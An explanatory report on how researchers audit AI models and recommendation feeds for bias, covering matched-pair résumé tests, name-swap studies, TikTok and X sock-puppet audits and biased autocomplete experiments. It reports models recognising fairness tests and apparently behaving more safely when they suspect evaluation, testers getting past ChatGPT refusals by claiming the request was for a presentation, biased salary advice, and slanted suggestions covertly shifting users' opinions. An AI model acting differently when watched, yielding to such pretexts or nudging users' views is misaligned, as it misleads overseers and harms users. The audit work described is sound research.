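Keita and colleagues ran the audit closest to the pay-advice example. They filled in each of 2,484 anonymous résumés twelve ways, once for every combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups, keeping the work history, education and skills the same. One administrator appears as Mrs. Emily Walker, an "understanding" professional and "people manager", in one version and as Mr. Ryan Allen, a "technical" professional and "technical lead", in another.

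Five models each estimated a salary for every version twice, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year. The expert role did not reliably shrink the gap.

The male and female versions differ, though, in both the wording and the line at the top that gives the name, title and pronouns. Keita and colleagues gave women warmer descriptions and men more assertive ones, because people tend to describe men and women that way in real references. To separate the effects of the name line and the wording, they crossed the two on 300 résumés, so that some men had the "female" wording and some women the "male" wording. The two effects then add up to the whole gap. The figures for the ordinary recruiter were as follows.

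| Model | Name, title and pronouns | Wording | Whole gap | Share from the name line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1.47% | 1.03% | 2.50% | 59% |
| Llama | 1.33% | 2.34% | 3.67% | 36% |
| Mistral | 1.19% | 2.48% | 3.67% | 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini | no clear effect | 1.03% | 0.62% | – |

In the senior role, only Llama responded detectably to the name line. The wording raised men's estimates in every model and both roles.

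If the $1,200 gap in the pay-advice example splits in the same proportions, about $400 to $700 comes from the woman's name and the rest from how she describes herself. An auditor who sends the same question twice and changes only the name would detect only the first part. Hiding users' names from the assistant would likewise fix only that part. It is harder to say whether the second part is unfair. "Understanding" is no reason to pay someone less, but a phrase such as "business leader" could be a fair sign of seniority.

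The models in this audit are old (OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5 before the crossed experiment began), and they were estimating pay for a recruiter, not advising a candidate. Bias may be worse in advice. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of three tasks by Sorokovikova and colleagues, in which bias was most pronounced in advice on salary negotiation. Keita and colleagues also note that EU law can require employers to examine an unexplained pay gap once it reaches 5%. Every average gap in their main study was smaller than that.

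### Why the audits disagree

Small changes to the prompt can create or remove a gap. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with the simple set-ups of earlier studies, in which an instruction not to discriminate brought the gaps close to zero. Then they added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The gap for one model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 points to 11.

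The prompt details interacted in unexpected ways. When the prompt included Meta's description of its culture, three leading models of the time showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points in their yes-or-no answers. The gaps vanished when the models reasoned step by step before answering, but returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps persisted when Karvonen and Marks deleted the diversity language from Meta's description, which suggests that this language was not the cause.

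Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed any of this. Karvonen and Marks found 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

An audit's result depends on the output it measures as well as the prompt. Karvonen and Marks found an advantage for women in interview decisions, while Keita and colleagues found a disadvantage in pay. The same model could do both, inviting more women to interview and then suggesting lower pay for them. An audit of only the interview decisions would find that the model favors women and would miss the disadvantage in pay.

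The most careful audit of newer models, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), found almost no demographic gaps. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The requests covered job applications, loan applications and emergency patients, with only the names changed. The models rated each case, made a yes-or-no decision on it, or ranked four cases at once. None of the 36 comparisons planned in advance showed a gap after correction for multiple tests. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as, or more than, any demographic difference did.

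| Audit | Models | Output | Who came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | Yes or no | White names by 2.12 points, men by 1.92 |
| Gao and colleagues | 13 models from 2024 to 2026 | Yes or no | Nobody, or Black names by up to 3.01 points |
| Karvonen and Marks | Models from 2025 and earlier, with realistic details | Yes or no | Black and female candidates by up to 12 points |
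| Keita and colleagues | Five older models | Salary | Men by 0.98% to 2.82% |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five models from 2026 | Rating, decision, ranking | Nobody, after correction |

These results do not establish that developers have solved the problem. Vohra and Ravikiran also tested how small a gap their audit could detect by planting artificial gaps in the rankings of patients. The audit measured a planted gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, but it could not distinguish gaps of 0.05 and 0.10 places from zero, and the dispute is about gaps of roughly that size. With extra data they could rule out a penalty of more than about 0.05 places in hiring, but not in lending or medicine. They did not test pay, and their prompts were short and plain, so the realistic details that affected earlier models might affect these too.

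Vohra and Ravikiran also found that when the four applications in a ranking were identical except for the names, the models ranked them as tied every time. When the models were asked afterwards what the request was for, 89% of their answers described it as a test of fairness or bias. Finding no bias in an obvious test may therefore be weak evidence of how a model treats real applicants. The models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't prove that they were hiding a preference. To make the test less obvious, Vohra and Ravikiran had the models rank applications of different quality and rotated the names, so that every group had the strong and weak ones equally often. Only 2% of the models' answers then described the request as a bias test.

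Random variation in a model's answers can also look like bias. In Keita and colleagues' study, models recommended lists of jobs with few titles in common for the male and female versions of a résumé. But in a small check with GPT-4o-mini, lists for a man and a woman overlapped as much as two lists from the same prompt. An audit therefore needs some pairs of identical prompts to measure how much answers vary by chance.

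A model can also look fair because it is bad at judging applicants. If it gives every résumé the same score, a matched-pair test will find no bias. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested eight AI platforms on matched résumés and then on résumés that didn't suit the job at all. Several platforms that had seemed relatively unbiased could not tell relevant from irrelevant experience.

### Changing the names on real requests

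All these auditors invented their own questions, but OpenAI has millions of real ones, which its researchers used for *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024). "First-person" fairness is fairness towards the person using the chatbot, as opposed to someone whose résumé it is judging. ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of conversations at the time, often because its memory feature had stored it.

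The researchers took the first message of a conversation and generated new answers as if the user had a different name. They couldn't replay whole conversations because a different first answer might have changed what the user wrote next. They then gave pairs of answers to another model, GPT-4o, without indicating which name each answer belonged to, and had it judge whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reinforce a harmful stereotype.

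Because a chatbot's answers vary, some pairs will look sexist by chance. Suppose a woman and a man each ask for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, and the chatbot picks between the two at random. In a quarter of pairs, the woman will get education and the man engineering. In another quarter, the reverse will happen. Eloundou and colleagues subtract the second rate from the first, so a chatbot that ignores names scores zero. ChatGPT did respond to names on a question like this, but the difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" projects to "some" projects.

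On a random sample of English requests, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for all six models. The rate was higher on open-ended tasks, exceeding 2% for GPT-3.5-turbo when it was asked to write a story. The researchers found no significant differences in answer quality. The 66 tasks they used to categorize requests, such as writing a résumé, covered only about a third of what people asked.

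A rate below 0.1% is partly reassuring for stereotypes, but it could still mean many affected conversations in a service with hundreds of millions of users. The figure's reliability depends on the judge, GPT-4o, whose ratings matched those of human raters well for gender (a correlation of 0.86) but poorly for stereotypes about Hispanic users (0.34). For GPT-4o-mini, rates were about twice as high when the chatbot learned the user's name from the memory feature as when it learned it from the user's written profile.

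This method could easily miss the lower pay advice. Someone comparing $58,800 with $60,000 in a single pair would probably put the difference down to chance, and so might GPT-4o, which was told to disregard minor differences. The gap becomes obvious only when someone extracts the salaries from thousands of answers and averages them. Eloundou and colleagues tried something similar. They had GPT-4o propose features that might differ between the two sets of answers, such as simpler language, and then count them across as many as 100,000 requests. This search might find a feature like "suggests a higher salary". But GPT-4o was oversensitive and often disagreed with people about which answer had a given feature, so the researchers present this part as a proof of concept.

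Outsiders can imitate the method but can't use the same data, because the conversations are private. Eloundou and colleagues published instructions for giving OpenAI's models an invented user profile, so that other researchers can run their own tests.

### Adverts that people never see

People can't complain about a job advert they were never shown. To study this, auditors vary the advert rather than the person, and look at who receives it. Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues did this on Facebook in *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019). They bought adverts for different kinds of work and asked Facebook to show them all to the same target audience. In the most extreme cases, adverts for jobs in the lumber industry reached an audience that was 90% male, while adverts for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female. Facebook's delivery system, not the researchers,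 chose which members of the target audience saw each advert.

More men than women may be qualified for lumber work. Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann controlled for such differences in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) by pairing jobs that need the same qualifications at companies with different workforces. For example, Domino's delivery drivers are mostly men, while Instacart's include many more women. Facebook's ad delivery reproduced that difference, but LinkedIn's did not.

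Both studies depended on figures that the platforms give advertisers about who saw an advert. A chatbot that suggests careers can steer people in the same way, but outsiders get no such figures for it and have to go back to using invented users. Keita and colleagues found that their models suggested a managerial job first slightly more often for men, by 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points. A woman whose first suggestion wasn't a managerial job would have no reason to think anything was missing.

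### New York's compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144 was one of the first laws in the world to require an independent bias audit of any algorithm, according to Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144* explains that an employer that uses an automated tool to evaluate candidates must commission an audit every year, publish a summary, and tell candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

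These are not matched-pair audits. The auditor works out how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, and divides each group's rate by that of the most successful group. A ratio below 0.8 is the traditional warning sign in American employment law. Such ratios can pick up problems that swapping names cannot. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, gave models about 10,000 real applications with the names removed, and GPT-4o still produced a ratio of 0.77 between the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring ethnic groups. But real applicants also differ in their qualifications, so the ratio alone can't show that the model treated anyone unfairly. (The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells a competing product that did better in the same test.)

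The bigger problem has been getting employers to comply. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement and found it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had found one possible breach, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 that the city had missed, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

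New York City did little checking on its own initiative, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, so it depended heavily on complaints. But when an employer doesn't disclose its software, applicants often don't know that software screened them, as the Comptroller's office pointed out in a statement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Those applicants don't know they may have a reason to complain. The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

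### Someone has to choose what to test

Testing models with matched pairs is fairly inexpensive. Anzenberg and colleagues estimated that scoring 1,000 applications cost between $0.80 and $21 in 2025, depending on the model. At those prices, the 48,048 requests that Gao and colleagues needed to test one model for racial bias would cost between about $40 and $1,000. Running an audit of that size for ten traits on each of OpenAI's 66 tasks would cost between about $25,000 and $670,000, which a large provider could afford for every new model.

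Models can now do much of the work of preparing test material, which used to be the slow part. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) used a chain of AI agents to write résumés and produce variants that differed in sex, age, language, place of residence or disability. They argue that manual audits can't keep up with how often companies retrain their software. But a model told to change only a candidate's age may also make the candidate sound less capable, and a lower score for that résumé will then look like age bias.

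An auditor has to choose a trait, a task and an outcome before creating the first pair, and the audit won't detect harm outside that choice. Most hiring audits have looked at race and sex. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, also varied age, and compared ten open-weight models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After that training, the models were 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants. An audit of only race and sex would have missed this, as would New York's compulsory audits, which don't cover age.

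The same study shows why a small gap in a model can matter more than a similar gap in one company. Kline, Rose and Walters found that discrimination varied widely between employers, so an applicant rejected by one could try another. But the trained models agreed with each other much more than the raw ones did. The share of applicants rejected by every model rose from 5.6% with the raw models to 17.3% with the trained ones, and reached 21.7% in the worst-affected group.

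Varying only names can also miss other signals of who someone is. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), an audit of medical advice from six families of models, cites earlier work in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone, and other work showing that a résumé's prose can reveal an applicant's identity after the name is removed. An auditor can vary dialect too, but it is much harder to write a matched pair for a habit of phrasing that nobody has thought of as a signal.

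Even a well-chosen audit measures the gap per answer, not the total harm, because the auditor doesn't know how many people asked or followed the advice. Most pairs also test only single questions from users with no history, so auditors need artificial accounts that build up a history to find out how a model treats long-standing users.

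## Sock-puppet testing

A sock puppet is a fake user account that a researcher runs to record what a system shows or says to it over time. A sock-puppet test compares what accounts receive after days or weeks of behaviour, while a matched-pair audit compares the answers to a single request. Suppose a video app shows a girl a few more dieting videos each week. She can't see the feed she would have had if she had lingered on other videos, so she may attribute the change to her own taste. A researcher can simulate both viewing patterns with separate accounts and compare their feeds.

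Real users can also share what they saw, a method called data donation. After violent demonstrations in France in autumn 2026, researchers collected 964,000 public TikTok videos with a total of 16 billion views. TikTok for Science's *Did TikTok fuel the violence of autumn 2026 in France?* (2026) explains that they still had to ask users for their watch histories, because public videos don't show what each person saw.

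Donated histories are hard to interpret because researchers don't control what the donors do. NYU's *What's in your TikTok feed?* found that men were 12.5% more likely than women to see videos about Trump during the 2024 US election. Damon McCoy, who co-directs the project behind that figure, could not say how much of the gap came from the algorithm and how much from what people wanted to watch. Researchers can separate the two by using sock-puppet accounts, which they control. But sock puppets can't show how many real people behave the same way, so estimating total harm also requires donated histories or the platform's own records.

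### One audit, step by step

*The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether TikTok targets advertising at children. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) bans online platforms from showing minors adverts based on profiling, which means using personal data to predict things such as someone's interests.

The researchers created pairs of fictional user accounts designed to differ only in date of birth. One account in each pair was aged 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. Both had the same gender and the same interest (beauty, fitness, gaming or politics), connected from Germany and ran at the same time of day.

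A new account has no history for an algorithm to use, so each one was trained for a day. It searched for terms such as "skincare", and a language model judged from each video's title and description whether it fitted the interest. If it did, the account watched the video to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. Training ended after 25 relevant videos or 51 candidates.

For the next ten days each account scrolled its feed for an hour a day, engaging with videos that fitted its interest and skipping the rest. The software recorded every video, including the skipped ones. Another model then sorted the videos into adverts bought through TikTok, promotions that influencers or brands had labelled, promotions they had not, and everything else. Two researchers checked 113 videos by hand and agreed with the model on about nine in ten. The sorting failed for the two politics accounts, whose feeds had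 become heavy with AI-generated satire and Pakistani politics, so the researchers dropped them. This left six accounts and 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 were commercial.

The last step was the comparison:

profiling effect = share of an account's adverts that match its interest − share of adverts on that topic among accounts of the same age with other interests

As an invented example, if 60% of the adverts shown to the teenager interested in beauty were about beauty, against 20% for the other teenagers, the effect would be 40 percentage points. Without subtracting the other teenagers' share, a topic that is popular with advertisers would look like targeting.

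Solarova and colleagues found no sign of profiling in the adverts that minors saw through TikTok's own advertising system, but the influencer and brand promotions they saw were matched to their interests. This profiling effect was five to eight times as strong as in formal adverts shown to adults, and it was strongest in unlabelled promotions. Under the DSA, something is an advert only if the platform itself is paid to promote it, so these promotions fall outside the ban.

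The evidence is weaker than the total of 7,095 videos suggests. The significance test treats each advert as a separate observation, but what an account sees depends partly on what it watched earlier. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) makes the same criticism of an earlier study, which compared 318 videos without accounting for which ones were shown to the same account. It notes that some recent audits average the results for each account before testing. Doing that here would leave six observations, from three minor accounts and three adult accounts.

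### What feeds have shown to sock puppets

In a much larger audit, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 sock puppets to find out whether YouTube leads people from ordinary political videos to extreme ones (*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*).

They first scored each video by who shared it on Twitter. Let *L* and *R* be the numbers of well-known left-wing and right-wing figures that those sharers followed. Then

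slant = (*R* − *L*) / (*R* + *L*)

A video scores +0.5 on a scale from −1 to +1 if the people who shared it followed 10 left-wing figures and 30 right-wing ones. Each sock puppet watched 100 videos, for 30 seconds each, from one of five bands of this scale. It then recorded its homepage and followed 20 "up next" recommendations in a row.

The first video on the homepage came from the sock puppet's own ideological band 58% of the time for far-left accounts and 65.5% of the time for far-right ones. Following successive recommendations hardly made the videos more extreme. The average slant of far-left videos shown to far-left accounts moved from −0.75 to −0.79, and that of far-right videos shown to far-right accounts moved from +0.77 to +0.79. But the share of recommendations from conspiracy, extremist and similar channels rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth. Although these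 rates are low, about 36% of the sock puppets came across at least one such recommendation.

These sock puppets always took the next recommendation, which real viewers don't always do. Haroon and colleagues cite a study of real viewing records that found little evidence that the algorithm was driving people to radical videos. Both results can be true, since YouTube may recommend such videos to many people who never click on them. To measure harm, researchers need to know how often people watch these videos, which sock puppets can't show.

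The best-known recent audit is *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, published in *Nature* in 2026. The researchers, at NYU Abu Dhabi, describe their method in *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*. Every week from late April to early November 2024, they set up 21 new accounts on phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Each account watched up to 400 videos from channels aligned with one party, then spent six days passively watching whatever TikTok recommended.

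TikTok accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos did. The gap was wider for videos attacking an account's own side. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of what the Democratic accounts saw, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of what the Republican accounts saw. The researchers built 48 models to test whether likes, comments, shares and follower counts could explain the skew, and none came close to explaining it. They couldn't tell whether TikTok had designed the skew or it emerged from the system's response to the videos on offer. The training videos also weren't perfectly matched, since the Republican channels belonged more often to independent creators and the Democratic ones to officeholders.

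In a survey of 1,008 American TikTok users, Republicans were more likely to report seeing positive content about their own side, while Democrats reported no equivalent pattern. This fits the experiment's results, although respondents could see only their own feeds. The OECD's public incident monitor now lists the finding as *TikTok Algorithm Systematically Favored Republican Content During 2024 US Elections* (2026), based on evidence from dummy accounts.

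### Results that depend on the account and the year

A year later, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) found the opposite tilt in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*. They ran 68 accounts with American addresses in September 2025 and January 2026. Accounts simulating an interest in US politics drifted towards left-leaning videos. On climate change and vaccines, TikTok moved accounts towards neutral material.

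TikTok's algorithm or the news may have changed between the two audits. Pecher and colleagues suspect events in the United States. The accounts also behaved differently. The 2024 accounts ran on phones and watched everything, whereas the 2025 accounts used the website and liked and bookmarked videos that matched their views. Two YouTube audits published in 2023 also disagreed. Haroon and colleagues saw signs of a right-wing bias, while the NYU Abu Dhabi team reported a left-leaning skew.

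The way sock-puppet accounts behave can determine whether there is any effect to detect. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) describes an initial pilot in which accounts passively watched large numbers of partisan videos. TikTok's recommendations hardly became more political, so the team had to design a more elaborate training phase. If they had stopped at the pilot, they might have concluded that TikTok doesn't personalise political content.

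Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tested how well such findings hold up over time. They reran two earlier audits of what makes TikTok personalise a feed, one of them more than three years old. In each test, a control account watched videos in a standard way while a paired account did one thing differently, such as liking certain videos, following creators or watching for longer. Each account saw 250 videos in each of four sessions.

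To see how much feeds vary by chance, the researchers ran two accounts that behaved identically. They compared the feeds by their hashtags, counting the tags that two videos shared as a fraction of all the tags on either. The average similarity was 10%, down from 35% in the older study. Two accounts can now see very different videos even when they behave identically, so an audit with one account per condition may mistake chance variation for an effect.

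The main finding had also changed. In the earlier audits, following a creator shaped the feed most, and watching a video had about as much effect as liking it. Mosnar and colleagues found that watching had the most effect. But when they requested their accounts' data from TikTok under EU privacy law, most of the likes and follows were missing. The same thing happened to ordinary accounts that used only the website. Part of the apparent change may therefore be due to the website failing to record likes and follows. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) avoids this problem by auditing the mobile app, which earlier researchers had mostly not studied because it is harder to automate.

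The choice of measure also changed the conclusion. By the strict hashtag count, accounts in other countries mostly had feeds almost unrelated to those of American accounts. When Mosnar and colleagues instead counted two videos as similar if they shared any tag, feeds in different countries were about 65% similar, compared with 80–90% among the American accounts.

The repeat took about nine person-months. One team's published code lacked essential parts, and the other's was no longer available. TikTok changed the structure of its pages several times during the study and banned 20 of the accounts during or after it. The code for *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) comes with a warning that platform updates may break it.

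A single audit shows how one feed treated one kind of behaviour at one time. That can be enough to show that a platform broke a rule in December 2025, but someone has to repeat the same test to show whether the platform has since fixed the problem. Haroon and colleagues built a website that publishes YouTube's recommendations to left, moderate and right sock puppets every day. A regulator who wanted to check a promised fix would need something similar.

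### AI agents as the artificial users

Most sock puppets follow a script, such as "like every video with this hashtag", and the script usually changes along with the identity. An account posing as a young progressive woman has a different name and birth date from one posing as an elderly conservative man, but it also clicks on different things, so either the profile or the clicks could explain a difference between their feeds.

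In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) varied users' behavior and their visible demographics separately on X, formerly Twitter. They wrote 14 personas based on US census data and a survey of political types. For each post in the feed, GPT-4o read a description of the persona and chose whether to like the post, follow its author, open the replies or ignore it. Each persona had many accounts, all using the same description. A quarter of these accounts gave X details that matched the description. The rest each had one detail that didn't match: a birth date from another age group, a name of the other gender, or an IP address in another place. For example, an account could behave like a 35-year-old but have the birth date of a 70-year-old.

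Let *π* be the behaviour, *s*₀ and *s*₁ two visible identities, and *Y* an outcome such as the share of toxic posts. The experiment estimates

Δ = E[*Y* | *s*₁, *π*] − E[*Y* | *s*₀, *π*]

where E stands for the average over many accounts. Because *π* is the same in both terms, a constant quirk in how GPT-4o plays the part cancels out. In principle a script could do this too, and Solarova and colleagues did something close to it with age. The agents' real advantage is that they can react to posts nobody anticipated.

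Morosini and colleagues planned 1,120 accounts but ran only 826 because the rest failed verification. The accounts ran for up to 24 days, starting on election day in November 2024. They don't report a total cost. Each of the 243,259 posts needed a call to GPT-4o, and each account needed its own email inbox and residential internet connection.

The accounts alternated between the "Following" feed, which shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order, and the "For You" feed, which shows posts the algorithm selects. The table gives the share of each kind of post in the Following feed and how much higher or lower that share was in For You.

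| Kind of post | Share of Following feed | All accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | no clear change | no clear change | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | no clear change |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

The percentages are relative, so +39.2% means toxic posts rose from 3.9% to about 5.4% of the feed. Some of the change comes from the wider pool of authors that For You draws on, not from how it ranks them.

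Morosini and colleagues found that changing the visible age, gender or location made little difference on average across personas. Two of 18 tests were significant at the 5% level, and neither remained so after correction for multiple testing. But when they analyzed each persona separately, 26 of 252 effects were significant at that level, about twice as many as expected by chance, and joint tests rejected the hypothesis that all the effects were zero. The same change of identity seemed to increase a type of content for some personas and decrease it for others, so the effects cancelled out in the average. An auditor who compared all the "older" accounts with all the "younger" ones could therefore miss harm to a particular group. With at most 20 accounts for each combination, the experiment couldn't reliably identify which groups were affected, and the researchers call this part of the analysis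 exploratory.

The agents were also unusual users, opening the replies to 57% of posts and following only 13 authors in the whole experiment. Morosini and colleagues answer that the agents need only behave consistently and realistically enough to trigger personalisation. This is a fair defence of the comparisons between matched accounts, but it is less convincing for the table, because a feed adapts to the behaviour of whoever is using it.

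### Simulated teenagers and long conversations

This design could also be used outside social media, for example to test a chatbot with a memory. Two accounts could hold the same conversations for three months, except that one user mentions being a mother and the other a father, and then both could ask what salary to request. OpenAI's name-swapping study found that one model gave more stereotyped answers when it took the name from memory, which is a reason to expect that such histories affect a chatbot's answers.

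Published chatbot tests have mostly been simpler. For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They judged more than half of 1,200 answers harmful. When ChatGPT refused, they could often get an answer by saying the information was for a presentation or a friend.

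The test established that a persistent teenager could get dangerous advice from ChatGPT in mid-2025. It had no matched adult accounts, so it couldn't show whether ChatGPT responded more cautiously to children than to adults. It also didn't measure how often real teenagers ask for such advice, and OpenAI has replaced the model several times since.

Simulating a long conversation is harder than simulating a scroll through a feed, because the user's words shape the rest of the conversation. A fixed script stops making sense as soon as the chatbot gives an unexpected answer. An AI agent can respond to such answers, but conversations that begin identically soon diverge, so the auditor needs many runs to distinguish the effect of a persona from chance. Testing 20 personas at each of two ages, with 50 runs each and 200 messages per run, takes 400,000 messages for a single topic. If the chatbot remembers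 earlier conversations, the timing of messages matters too, because an account that sends three months of messages in one afternoon doesn't resemble a person. A model playing a distressed teenager may also be more articulate, or more easily comforted, than a real one.

Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in 5% of real conversations with distressed users, but in only 1% of those it takes for a test, and that it suspects 80% of the simulated ones. The auditor will measure

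0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%

which is little more than a third of the true rate. A larger sample won't help, because it only makes the estimate of 1.8% more precise. A bad result still counts for something, since the chatbot gave the dangerous reply even though it may have been on its guard, unless it took the conversation for fiction and played along.

Comparisons between accounts can also be misleading. If the simulated adult is convincing but the simulated teenager sounds like an adult's idea of one, the chatbot may be more careful with the teenager only because the conversation looks like a test. The auditor would then mistake this caution for protection of children. Auditors can reduce the risk by basing personas on donated conversations and by checking whether the model is equally likely to treat either account as a test, although its responses may not show this.

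### Permission to run the tests

Automated accounts usually break a platform's terms of service. Researchers also have to disguise them with the same techniques that propagandists use, so platforms have a legitimate reason to try to detect them. Only 323 of the NYU Abu Dhabi team's 567 runs were usable, and stricter bot detection on TikTok ended the team's work a week after the election.

American researchers have some legal protection. Before running their audits, Haroon and colleagues consulted university lawyers, and Morosini and colleagues worked with a law clinic. Morosini and colleagues rely on *Sandvig v. Barr*, a case brought by researchers who wanted to test job websites with fake accounts. The court held that breaking a website's terms in this way was not a crime under the federal hacking law. A platform can still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract. In 2021 Facebook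 disabled the accounts of researchers on McCoy's project, who had been collecting donated data about political adverts. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its research on hate speech, and a judge dismissed the case in 2024.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue researchers who test their systems in good faith and follow rules on disclosure. Companies would also promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts, with independent reviewers helping to decide who qualifies. The second promise matters at least as much for sock-puppet testing, because a suspension partway through a test destroys an account history that took weeks to build.

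In the EU, Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a right to data from very large platforms and search engines, which are those the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Vetted researchers can apply through a national regulator for internal data to study systemic risks, such as threats to elections or to children. Article 40(12) covers data that are publicly accessible on the platform. Mosnar and colleagues read this as permission to break terms of service for research on systemic risks. That reading is disputable because a feed assembled for one account is arguably not public.

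Article 40 is easiest to apply to a chatbot inside a designated platform, as Grok is inside X. A stand-alone chatbot would have to be designated itself, most plausibly as a search engine. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, well above the threshold for designation. But a designation based on search might not cover conversations in which someone asks about pay or confides in the chatbot. Those conversations are also private, so researchers could not use Article 40(12) to study them. They would have to persuade a regulator that they need the provider's internal records, or keep testing with invented users.

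## Experiments and population statistics

Researchers can use artificial accounts to detect slanted advice, but not to measure whether people change their minds or miss out on jobs as a result. To measure those effects, they have to compare groups of people, as researchers did with smoking. Suppose an assistant makes its users slightly more favourable to the death penalty. If 1,000 users average 3.4 on a five-point scale of support and 1,000 similar people who wrote without the assistant average 3.0, something has probably shifted the users' views, even though nobody can tell which users were affected.

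The difficulty lies in the word "similar". People who choose to use an assistant may be younger or more liberal than people who don't, and either difference could explain the gap. Researchers can avoid this problem by tossing a coin to decide who gets the assistant. A coin toss is unrelated to age, politics or anything else about a person, including traits that nobody thought to measure. Apart from the assistant, the two groups therefore differ only by chance, and the second group shows roughly what would have happened to the first:

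average effect = average outcome with the assistant − average outcome without it

### Autocomplete that changes opinions

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) used this design in two experiments with 2,582 people in total. They registered their plans for both experiments before collecting data.

In the first experiment in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone. Others saw autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had told to favour testing, and could add one to the essay by pressing tab. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without help. The people who saw the slanted suggestions ended up nearly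 half a point closer to the AI's position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than those who wrote alone. Reading the list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone don't explain the shift.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. The participants then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and GPT-4 supplied suggestions that leaned left or right depending on the topic. Opinions again moved towards the AI's position, while the control group's opinions did not change.

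About three-quarters of participants with AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the bias beforehand and told others immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift in their views, so a label disclosing the bias might not protect users.

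About 30% of the people who saw suggestions in the first experiment accepted none of them, but their opinions still shifted. This comparison is less reliable because participants chose whether to accept suggestions. However, people who disliked standardised tests were presumably the most likely to reject the suggestions, which would make this group look less persuaded than it was.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation of how AI suggestions can affect writing even when the writer ignores them. The researchers interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Suggestions appeared when the writer stopped typing for about two seconds, often before they had finished thinking. Writers then spent their effort judging the AI's ideas and building on them instead of coming up with their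 own. A topic was more likely to appear in the final essay if a suggestion had raised it, even after the researchers accounted for text the writer had accepted directly. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit the result.

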